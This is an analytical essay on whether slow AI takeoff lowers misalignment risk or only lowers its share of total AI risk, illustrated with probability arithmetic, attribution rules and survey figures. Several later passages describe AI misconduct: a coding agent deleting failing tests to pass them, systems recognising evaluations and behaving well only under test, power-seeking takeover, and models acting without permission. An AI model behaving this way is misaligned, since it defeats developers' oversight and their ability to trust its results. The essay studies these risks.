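# Does Slow AI Takeoff Lower Misalignment Risk or Only Its Share of the Total?

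## Slow takeoff, the sources of AI risk, and the two claims

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long this period will last, and many think its length affects how dangerous it will be. One danger is misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Misalignment risk is the risk that such systems cause a catastrophe. Someone who expects a long, or "slow", takeoff might conclude that misalignment is less of a worry.

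That sentence has two meanings. The speaker may mean that slow takeoff makes a misalignment catastrophe less probable, perhaps because people will find and correct faults in weaker systems before stronger ones exist. This is the level claim. It concerns the level of the risk, meaning the absolute probability of a catastrophe from one source over a stated period. Or the speaker may mean that slow takeoff gives other dangers, such as war or terrorism with AI tools, more room to grow, so that misalignment makes up a smaller part of the total risk. This is the share claim. A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone who holds only the share claim has no reason to think that people are any safer from misaligned AI, and some reason to think that the world as a whole is more dangerous.

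### How long a takeoff lasts

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is clock time. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measured takeoff from the first near-human-level AI to AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days, and slow if it took years or decades. According to the forecasting group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A five-year takeoff is therefore slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

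The argument about misalignment depends only on the less demanding of these boundaries. Here, "slow takeoff" means that takeoff lasts years or more and that powerful but less capable AI is in wide use before the most capable systems exist. This leaves some time for people to notice faults and for other dangers to grow.

A different measure uses the world economy. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff would probably be slow, meaning that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. This has since become a standard test. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3%, roughly the recent pace, doubling takes more than two decades. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include growth with no precedent in modern history. Christiano expected this because a slightly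 worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so slightly worse versions of very powerful AI should arrive first and already transform the economy.

History mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, times when gross world product doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier over a period four times as long. It found one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. That is some reason to expect the four-year doubling to come first, but a record with so few changes of growth rate is weak evidence about a technology without a close precedent.

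The same takeoff can also be slow by one measure and fast by the other. A set of slides on an economic model of AI progress, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, separates the speed at which AI improves from the speed at which its impact on the world increases. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's measure is based on the first, and Christiano's is based on the second. If AI improves steadily for ten years but businesses are slow to adopt it, and then the most capable systems remake the economy within months, the takeoff is slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's measure and fast by Christiano's. Ability seems the better guide to when a system could do catastrophic harm, since a system could do that harm before it raises economic output. But wide use exposes weaker systems to real conditions, where their faults may show.

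### Gradual, continuous and widely shared

"Slow" and "gradual" are close to synonyms in ordinary speech, and a good deal of confusion starts there. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguished five things that people have in mind when they talk about a dramatic takeoff:

- a fast takeoff, in which AI moves very rapidly from a lower level of ability to a much higher and riskier one;
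- a discontinuous takeoff, in which it makes that move much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted;
- a concentrated takeoff, which leaves one actor (possibly an AI system) with much more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else;
- an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress enough to produce explosive growth, at least for a while;
- recursive self-improvement, in which one particular system repeatedly improves itself.

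These can come apart. Carlsmith's own example is a takeoff that is fast but follows previous trends, with no group far ahead of another.

Progress is continuous if it stays close to its past trend, even if that trend is very steep. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. If one new system delivers an improvement that would have taken ten years on the old trend, that is a ten-year discontinuity.

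A slow takeoff can still be steep. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 100 units while AI output triples every year, AI output goes from about 1 unit to 4, 11, 33, 100 and then 300. Total output rises from 101 to 200 over the first four years, which is a doubling once any ordinary human growth is added, and from 200 to 400 in the fifth. The four-year doubling comes first, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though AI output grows from a hundredth of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would double within a year from a point where AI produced only an eighth as much as humans, with no four-year doubling beforehand. On these assumptions, the border between slow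 and fast takeoff is roughly a tripling of AI output each year.

The blog Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski. The post discusses a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which estimates how fast AI improves once AI helps to build it. Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected superintelligence 1 to 12 months after that. Many people, including the blog's writer, had called this kind of forecast "slow takeoff". Cotton-Barratt and Ord start measuring only near human level, and by their definition most of the 1-to-12-month range is fast.

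Takeoff speed also doesn't determine how concentrated power will be, since several laboratories could go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and one laboratory could keep its lead through a slow one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect slow takeoff to spread power more widely, because developers would license out copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. This is a tendency, and it depends on developers choosing to license their systems.

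The distinctions matter because arguments about "slow takeoff" often depend on a related property. The hope that weak systems will show the same faults as strong ones depends mainly on continuity, while the time available to repair those faults depends on speed. The fear that many states and groups will have dangerous AI at once depends on distribution, so a slow takeoff inside one secretive project would do little to support it.

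### Four sources of catastrophe

Misalignment's share of the total risk depends on the other sources of AI catastrophe, so those need definitions too. In a misalignment catastrophe, companies might deploy AI agents to run research and trade, and the agents might use that access to gain money, computers and influence for their own goals, until people could no longer stop them. Misuse is harm that people intend and AI helps them cause, as when a terrorist group uses a model's guidance to make a pandemic virus. In an accident, the AI fails, but nobody intends the harm and the AI has no aim that conflicts with its operators' aims. For example, a missile-warning system might mistake a faulty sensor reading for an attack, and a government might launch a real attack in response. Structural risk comes from the situation people and states are in, such as a race or a growing concentration of power.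 Two rival powers might each hand military decisions to poorly tested AI for fear that the other will do so first, and end up in a war that neither wanted.

Carlsmith gives a good reason not to classify misalignment as an accident, even though nobody wants it to happen. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive, even when contamination spreads, whereas an AI system that seeks power would actively work against the people trying to contain it. It therefore needs different remedies. For example, its safety tests have to allow for the possibility that it is behaving well in order to pass, which ordinary safety tests do not.

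Race pressure is harder to separate from misalignment. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that some developers will deploy systems they know to be prone to seeking power, for profit or competitive advantage. If such a system then causes a catastrophe, the race is part of the cause. The workable rule is to classify a catastrophe by what does the damage. It counts as misalignment if AI systems pursuing unintended goals do the damage, whatever led people to deploy them. Under a different rule, misalignment's share could shrink just because catastrophes were reclassified, without anyone being safer. Classifying by what does the damage also complicates the share claim, because a slow takeoff that intensifies races may increase misalignment risk along with the other sources.

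### The two claims stated exactly

Carlsmith's report gives an example of a level. In April 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The estimate is for one source of risk over a fixed period. It doesn't give misalignment's share of the total probability of AI catastrophe, because Carlsmith set the other dangers from AI aside. That share is the probability that misalignment was the cause, given that an AI catastrophe has happened.

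The level claim is that a misalignment catastrophe is less likely under slow takeoff than under fast takeoff, regardless of the risk from other sources. The post *Redefining Fast Takeoff* reports Bostrom's argument for this claim, which is that slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and solve the alignment problem. Whether he is right depends on facts about misalignment, such as whether faults show early and whether repairs last.

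The share claim is that slow takeoff lowers misalignment's share of AI risk by making other sources larger. The evidence for it comes from how fast misuse, accidents and structural dangers grow while less capable AI spreads, which a person could establish without examining any misaligned system. Someone who says "in a slow takeoff I would worry more about war than about rogue AI" has ranked two dangers without giving a probability for either. Misalignment's share can fall just because the total has risen, so the ranking is compatible with a misalignment risk that is lower than before, unchanged, or higher.

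### The pace of progress in late 2026

Both claims apply only if takeoff is slow, which was a much less safe assumption by late 2026 than in 2018. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

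There was also evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, had singled this out as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when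 models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, who proposed the slow-takeoff test, now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and is calling for a pause.

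What the benchmarks measure is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. This is a serious objection to claims about what AI can do today, but a weaker one to claims about the speed of progress. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap is a delay of about a year and a half, though Naam finds the gap widening, which would make the delay longer. The doubling time looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's treatment of human completion times and never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, though the horizons themselves proved much less certain.

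None of this settles how long takeoff will last, because takeoff could start soon and still be slow. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the METR findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back. Even without that acceleration, he expects automated research to make progress two to three times faster, which would fit six years of development at the old pace into two or three. A takeoff of that length only just counts as slow under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's time-based definition, and Davidson doubts that people could handle it.

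## How a probability and a share of the total come apart

Let p_m be the probability of a misalignment catastrophe over some period, and let p_o be the probability of a catastrophe from any other AI source over the same period. Assume for now that the sources are exclusive, meaning that at most one catastrophe happens and that it has exactly one source. That is too tidy for real catastrophes, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The total probability of an AI catastrophe is then p_m + p_o, and misalignment's share of it, s, is

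s = p_m / (p_m + p_o)

The level claim is only about p_m, but the share depends just as much on p_o, so news about terrorism or war can change the share even when nobody has learned anything about misaligned AI.

### What makes the share rise or fall

Suppose p_m grows by a small fraction g_m and p_o by a small fraction g_o. The total then grows by the average of the two, weighted by how much of the total each source makes up, which is s × g_m + (1 − s) × g_o. When the top and bottom of a fraction both change slightly, the fraction itself changes by about the difference between their growth rates. So the proportional change in the share is

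g_m − [s × g_m + (1 − s) × g_o] = (1 − s) × (g_m − g_o)

The share falls whenever p_m grows more slowly than p_o, even if p_m is growing. For example, suppose the probability for misalignment rises from 10% to 10.2%, a relative increase of 2%, while the probability for everything else rises from 5% to 5.4%, a relative increase of 8%. Misalignment risk has risen, but its share of the total has fallen from 66.7% to 65.4%. The formula gives nearly the same answer. A third of the difference between the two growth rates is 2%, and a relative drop of 2% would take the share to 65.3%.

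The formula is only approximate for large changes. An exact version uses the ratio p_m / p_o, which is the odds that a catastrophe came from misalignment. The share depends only on these odds and falls when they fall. If p_m doubles while p_o quadruples, the odds halve, so the share falls.

Because of the factor 1 − s, the same evidence changes different people's shares by different amounts. Suppose the risk from other sources doubles and p_m stays the same. Someone who attributed half of the total risk to misalignment should now attribute a third, while someone who attributed 95% should go down only to about 90%. Both responses are correct, though the second person may look stubborn.

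### The same share at different levels

The probabilities in this table are hypothetical. Each slow takeoff is an alternative to the fast one in the first row.

| Takeoff | Misalignment (p_m) | Other sources (p_o) | Total | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 5% | 15% | 67% |
| Slow: misalignment falls, others unchanged | 4% | 5% | 9% | 44% |
| Slow: misalignment unchanged, others grow | 10% | 12.5% | 22.5% | 44% |
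| Slow: both grow | 12% | 15% | 27% | 44% |
| Slow: both fall | 6% | 3% | 9% | 67% |

Three of the slow takeoffs have the same 44% share because the odds drop from 2 to 0.8 in each, but their levels of risk are very different. When only misalignment changes, its probability falls by more than half, and total risk falls too. When both risks grow, misalignment is more likely than under fast takeoff, and total risk is three times as high as when only misalignment changes.

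The level claim is true if misalignment falls to 4% and false if it stays at 10% or rises to 12%. The share claim is true only in the last two cases, because it requires the share to fall as a result of growth in other sources, and they don't grow in the first case. Both claims are true if misalignment is 8% and other sources are 10%. The share is again 44%, the level is lower than under fast takeoff, and the other sources are larger.

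The last row shows the reverse problem. If better safety practice cuts every AI risk by two-fifths, misalignment risk falls from 10% to 6%, a large improvement, but its share of the total stays at 67%. Anyone who followed only the share would wrongly conclude that slow takeoff had not reduced misalignment risk.

Misalignment risk is its share of the total risk multiplied by that total. A drop in the share from 67% to 44% therefore means a lower misalignment risk only if the total grows by less than half, which here means from 15% to under 22.5%. Imagining that a catastrophe has happened and asking what caused it doesn't reveal the total. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* takes this approach, as did a 2021 survey of researchers. Its writer guesses that a combination of factors will be to blame if the arrival of very advanced AI goes badly, but also thinks that things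 will more likely than not go very well. Someone who thought disaster was nearly certain could just as reasonably make the same guess about blame.

### A survey that gives both numbers

Published estimates usually give either a probability or a share of the total, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives both. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that respondents estimated the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause and the probability of an AI-related one. The survey defined a global catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start.

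The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. The institute also divided each respondent's AI estimate by their estimate for all causes to get AI's share of catastrophic risk. The median share was roughly 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress. The probability is therefore five times as high under rapid progress, while the share is a little over twice as high.

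The total risk can't be reliably worked out from those figures, because a median of ratios can differ from a ratio of medians. The median is the middle answer to one question, and different experts can be in the middle for different questions. Suppose one expert puts AI risk at 1% and total risk at 10%, another puts them at 2% and 4%, and a third at 9% and 10%. The median AI risk is 2% and the median total is 10%, so dividing the medians gives a share of 20%. But the experts' own shares are 10%, 50% and 90%, so the median share is 50%. In LEAP's rapid scenario the two methods happen to agree, since the median estimate for all causes was 15% and 10% is two-thirds of that. They may not agree in the slow scenario.

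With that warning, suppose a single expert had given all the medians. Under rapid progress, the total is 15% and AI accounts for 10%, which leaves 5% for everything else. Under slow progress, if AI's 2% is about 30% of the total, the total is around 6.7%, which leaves 4.7% for everything else. The risk from other causes would then be almost the same, and AI's share would be lower under slow progress because AI would be less dangerous. This resembles the hypothetical slow takeoff in which only misalignment falls, and it looks more like a level claim than a share claim.

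The forecasters' reasons are consistent with this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

But the claim is about the level of risk from AI as a whole, compared with every other cause of mass death. A terrorist's AI-designed virus and an AI takeover could both count as AI-related, while a natural pandemic would be among the other causes. Misalignment could therefore make up nearly all of the AI risk in one scenario and very little of it in the other without changing these results, so they can't show how slow progress affects the balance between misalignment and misuse.

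"Slow progress" in the survey isn't slow takeoff either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a related survey that involved the same institute, used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Neither scenario specifies how long takeoff lasts. The slow scenario could still be followed by a takeoff that begins in 2040 and lasts a week, and the rapid one might be part of a takeoff that began in 2027 and lasted a decade. The scenarios also describe what AI can do rather than how widely it is used, while a slow takeoff as defined here requires less capable AI to be in wide use first.

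People disagree even about what counts as slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objected that the slow scenario in an earlier LEAP wave already assumed something close to artificial general intelligence. One of the report's authors replied that others thought AI had already reached that level. Given how fast time horizons have grown, the reply now looks more accurate than the objection, at least for software.

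The same post gives a reason to be careful with the levels. In 2023, the institute asked people to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percent, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events for comparison. If the wording of a question inflates a respondent's answers for AI and for all causes by the same factor, the inflation cancels out when the institute divides one by the other. LEAP's shares may therefore be more reliable than its levels. For the same reason, a share can't show whether the risk is 1 in 20 or 1 in 15 million.

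### Levels and shares over longer periods

Real forecasts over different periods also show the probability and the share moving in opposite directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents forecasts that four leading AI models made in September 2026, using the same threshold of 10% of the world's population. The median forecast for a catastrophe with AI as the proximate cause was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 8.5% and 19%. The probability of an AI-caused catastrophe roughly doubles between 2050 and 2100, while AI's share of the total, calculated by dividing the medians, falls from 71% to 65%.

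The human experts in LEAP gave lower numbers when they weren't asked to assume a particular pace of progress. Their medians were 2% for AI and 4.2% for all causes by 2050, and 5% and 10% by 2100. The probability for AI more than doubles here too, but AI's share of the total rises only from 48% to 50%.

A longer period gives every danger more time, so the falling share in the AI models' estimates doesn't mean that AI is safer over a century than over 25 years. This is clear when comparing periods, but the mistake is easier to make when comparing a slow takeoff with a fast one, because it isn't obvious which dangers have grown. A share also needs a stated period, just as a probability does. The same AI models' medians for risk by 2030 were 0.47% for AI and 1.1% in total, a share of only 43%.

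### Catastrophes with more than one cause

The formula for the share assumed that each catastrophe has a single source, which is false if a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong. Suppose a company has good reason to distrust its newest AI system but deploys it anyway because a rival is about to release something similar, and the system takes over. The takeover required both the misaligned system and the reckless race, since without the race the company would have kept testing.

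Suppose the total probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%. Three of those ten percentage points come from catastrophes that a misaligned system would cause even without a race. Two come from catastrophes, such as a war, that a race would cause without any misaligned system. The other five come from catastrophes that require both. Solving misalignment would remove eight of the ten points, and ending the race would remove seven. Counted this way, misalignment's share is 80% and the race's share is 70%, which adds up to 150%.

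The arithmetic is correct, and epidemiologists often get sums like this. They commonly define a risk factor's share of a disease as the fraction of cases that would disappear without it. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* expresses this as what would have happened to each person if their risk factors had been set differently. A heart attack may be partly due to each of smoking, inactivity and a poor diet. As *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* points out, such a case counts towards all three, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

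Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, give an example from a worldwide study of deaths from oesophageal cancer. The study attributed 39.1% of deaths to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to eating too little fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These shares add up to 115.8%, even before other causes are counted. Lee and Wu instead count combinations of factors separately. Smoking without any of the other four factors then accounts for 16.3% of deaths. Deaths from any one of the five factors acting alone total 41.9%, and combinations of the factors account for about a third. The remaining 25.4% have other causes, which brings the total to 100%.

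The method depends on assumptions that Lee and Wu say are hard to check. One is that the factors occur independently of one another, which the method assumes when only their overall shares are known. That would be a poor assumption for AI, because a race makes developers more likely to deploy misaligned systems. Counting combinations separately also doesn't determine how much of each combination to blame on each factor. That requires a rule, and the table applies several to the hypothetical race.

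| Rule for assigning blame | Misalignment's share | Race's share |
|---|---|---|
| Count every catastrophe that removing the cause would prevent | 80% | 70% |
| Where both are needed, blame what does the damage, the AI system | 80% | 20% |
| Where both are needed, blame what led people to deploy it, the race | 30% | 70% |
| Where both are needed, blame each equally | 55% | 45% |

Misalignment's share ranges from 30% to 80%, although every row describes the same dangers. The choice of rule can even determine whether the share rises or falls. Suppose a slow takeoff intensifies the race and raises the probability of a catastrophe that needs both causes from 5% to 8%, with everything else unchanged. The total is now 13%. Misalignment's share rises from 80% to about 85% if the rule attributes that kind of catastrophe to the AI system, but falls from 30% to about 23% if the rule attributes it to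 the race. So two people could agree about everything that is likely to happen in a slow takeoff and still disagree about whether misalignment's share will fall.

Lee and Wu's other example shows why combinations matter when choosing what to do. Among men in Taiwan, they attribute 18.5% of oral cancer deaths to chewing betel quid alone, 19.7% to smoking alone, and 27.1% to the two together. A programme that ended betel chewing would prevent the deaths from chewing alone and the deaths that required both, 45.6% in all. Judging it by the 18.5% would understate its value by more than half. Likewise, solving misalignment in the hypothetical race would remove eight points of risk, even under the rule that gives misalignment only 30% of the blame.

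Existing estimates of AI risk have this problem. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected judgments from 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than LEAP's. The experts put the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, if present practices continue, at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for concentration of power and 16.6% for competitive dynamics such as races. Of the 24 risks, 18 had a probability of at least 10%. Those 18 alone add up to at least 180%, so the sum can't be the probability of an AI catastrophe.

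One reason is that several separate catastrophes could happen, given the low threshold. Another is that the categories overlap. The dangerous capabilities category includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures. As Saeri and colleagues note, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs both there and under weapons. They also point out that the experts didn't estimate the probability of at least one catastrophe, and that the outcomes are probably correlated. The study is useful for comparing levels, with the overlaps in mind, but dividing misalignment's figure, about 17%, by the sum of all 24 wouldn't give its share.

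LEAP has a milder form of the same difficulty. Respondents who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who attributed a smaller share saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right. The two groups may partly disagree about what will happen. But two forecasters who both expect AI to speed up a crisis that ends in nuclear war could still disagree about whether to call it an AI catastrophe.

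*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* includes a scenario in which no simple rule can easily assign blame. Job losses turn the public against AI, and data centre construction slows. A terrorist group uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government restricts new models to laboratories and national security. Rumours spread about what the secret models can do, partly because one or two of them have acted in the outside world without permission. China starts its own intensive secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

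If that ended in war, the attack would count as misuse, the unauthorised actions as misalignment, and the arms race as a structural danger. Classifying the war by what did the damage would make it structural, because a government would have ordered the strike. But misalignment would still seem to have played a part, because the models' unauthorised behaviour helped to start the arms race.

### Changing the share by changing the label

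Labels matter most for slow takeoff when humans lose control gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden jump in what AI can do. As AI spreads, the economy, the state and other social systems could respond less and less to what people want. Money can buy political influence, which can bring in more money, so a failure in one system can spread to another. Eventually people might be unable to command resources, affect what happens, or perhaps even keep themselves alive.

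Gradual disempowerment could go under either heading. The paper calls such social systems "misaligned", and the result is a world run by AI instead of people. But each AI system might be doing what its owner wants. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats gradual disempowerment as a new class of scenario, separate from the older accounts in which AI seizes control suddenly. In their discussion of the structural forces behind concentrated power, Saeri and colleagues mention a similar argument, that power is spread out today because economies and states need human labour.

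The earlier hypothetical slow takeoff had a 10% risk from misalignment and 12.5% from other sources. If 4 of those 10 percentage points are gradual loss of control, and a researcher reclassifies them as structural risk, misalignment falls to 6% and the other sources rise to 16.5%. Misalignment's share drops from 44% to 27%, but the total is still 22.5% because only the classification has changed.

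Moving gradual loss of control out of the misalignment category also lowers the probability labeled "misalignment" under slow takeoff. Before the move, that probability was 10% under both fast and slow takeoff, so it was false that slow takeoff lowered it. Now it is only 6% under slow takeoff, which looks like evidence that slow takeoff makes misalignment less dangerous. This could easily happen without anyone intending it. Gradual loss of control is mostly a danger of slow takeoff, so moving it removes much more risk from the slow takeoff figure than from the fast one. A comparison avoids this problem only if it uses the same definition for both and reports the total risk, which doesn't depend on how people divide it.

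If we classify a catastrophe by what does the damage, gradual loss of control falls into two categories. It is misalignment if AI systems with unintended goals slowly gain so much money and influence that people can't take it back, and structural if every system follows its owner's wishes but people lose power because nobody needs their work any more. Real cases may well be a mixture of both.

A survey's definition of catastrophe can exclude human disempowerment. LEAP's main catastrophe question counts an outcome only if more than a tenth of the population dies within five years, so humanity could lose all influence over its future without that counting as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this omission by asking AI models about disempowerment as a separate outcome, but the catastrophe figures alone still don't cover it.

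## The argument that slow takeoff makes a misalignment catastrophe less likely

The argument that slow takeoff makes a misalignment catastrophe less likely rests on trial and error. Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing what failed, which works as long as the early failures are small enough to survive. In a slow takeoff, AI developers would have years in which their systems could fail in instructive ways but were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, while a takeoff that lasted a week would leave almost no such period.

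Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this argument part of the company's public strategy in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he sorted possible futures by whether very capable AI arrives early or late and whether takeoff is fast or slow. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" was an early arrival followed by a slow takeoff. A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and society more time to adapt. An early arrival would make coordination easier. It would also tend to slow takeoff by reducing the "compute overhang", the stock of chips that developers could suddenly put to use once they found a better method.

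Only the part about slow takeoff is a claim that slow takeoff lowers the level of risk. A late start followed by a slow takeoff would be even safer if anyone could arrange it, so Altman's preference for an early start depends on a separate forecast that waiting makes a sudden takeoff more likely.

For slow takeoff to make a misalignment catastrophe less likely through trial and error, five things have to be true:

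1. Less capable systems show the same faults as later ones, in a milder form.
2. People notice these faults.
3. They correct the faults and don't merely hide them.
4. The corrections still work on more capable systems.
5. Developers and governments use the time that slow takeoff gives them.

Suppose a company tells its AI coding agent to make a program pass all its tests, and the agent sometimes deletes the tests that fail. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose. Customers complain about broken software, the company retrains the agent, and it stops deleting tests. A few years later, the company sells a far more capable agent that manages whole businesses and reports its results honestly because of what the company learned from the earlier one. In that case, slow takeoff has lowered the risk of a misalignment catastrophe.

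A takeoff might be slow because the technology is different from what would produce a fast one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. It might be too opaque to improve itself easily, which would slow takeoff but also make the AI harder for people to understand and control. They thought slow takeoff was so much better that it might still be worth accepting this drawback. More generally, if takeoff is slow because AI research yields little for the effort, alignment research may too.

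### Faults that appear early

The main reason to expect early warnings is that developers train weak and strong systems in similar ways. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that companies use reinforcement learning, or scored trial and error, to train agents to get as much reward as possible. This could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done. The same training could produce both an agent that deletes failing tests and one that deceives an auditor, so studying the first might teach people something about the second, which is more dangerous.

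Early systems would also help researchers choose what to work on. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call today's safety research nearsighted, because nobody knows what form the most capable AI will take, and work done now may not help with it. During a slow takeoff, researchers could study systems similar to the ones that worry them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this could make the research several times more valuable.

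But some faults can't appear until a system is capable enough. A system can't plan to deceive its testers until it can predict what they will check, and it can't show what it would do with a realistic chance of taking over until it has had one. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason to expect few systems of intermediate ability. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten the weakest professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI expects weak AI to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong AI to be well outside the human range. So there may be hardly any stage at which AI is about as capable as the people studying it.

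This is mostly a reason to expect a fast takeoff, while the level claim is about what happens if takeoff is slow. But a narrower version of MIRI's point still holds. Even in a takeoff that lasts for years, AI systems could quickly gain the abilities that matter most, such as long-term planning and deception. People would then learn little during those years about the faults that depend on those abilities.

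If the faults of weak systems predict the faults of strong ones, then the good behaviour of weak systems should also be some evidence that strong ones will behave well. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how much it matters for future AI that current systems mostly seem nice. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for staff at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. Both opinions can be right if easily detected faults, such as reward hacking, are the easy part of the problem. But anyone who thinks so has to give up part of the case for the level claim, because weak systems would then not show the most dangerous faults.

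### Noticing the faults

Faults in a widely used system are hard to miss. If a coding agent with a million customers occasionally deletes tests, one of them will eventually check and notice. If a laboratory keeps a system secret, only its own staff can find such faults. Small accidents also persuade people of the risk who would never have accepted a theoretical argument, and a slow takeoff allows more time for small accidents before a large one.

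Misalignment is harder to notice once a system can tell that someone is testing it. Christiano, who gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, said that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). A system's behaviour in a test would then be poor evidence of how it behaves in use. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the lectures, compared supervising a much more intelligent system to asking a five-year-old to supervise an adult, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

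Interpretability research may offer a way round this, because it tries to read what a model is computing internally instead of relying on its behaviour. A more capable model is probably better at acting well during a test, but it isn't obvious that it is better at keeping the test out of its internal computations. It is an open question whether these methods will be good enough soon enough. They also have to work on the systems that companies sell, not only on small research models.

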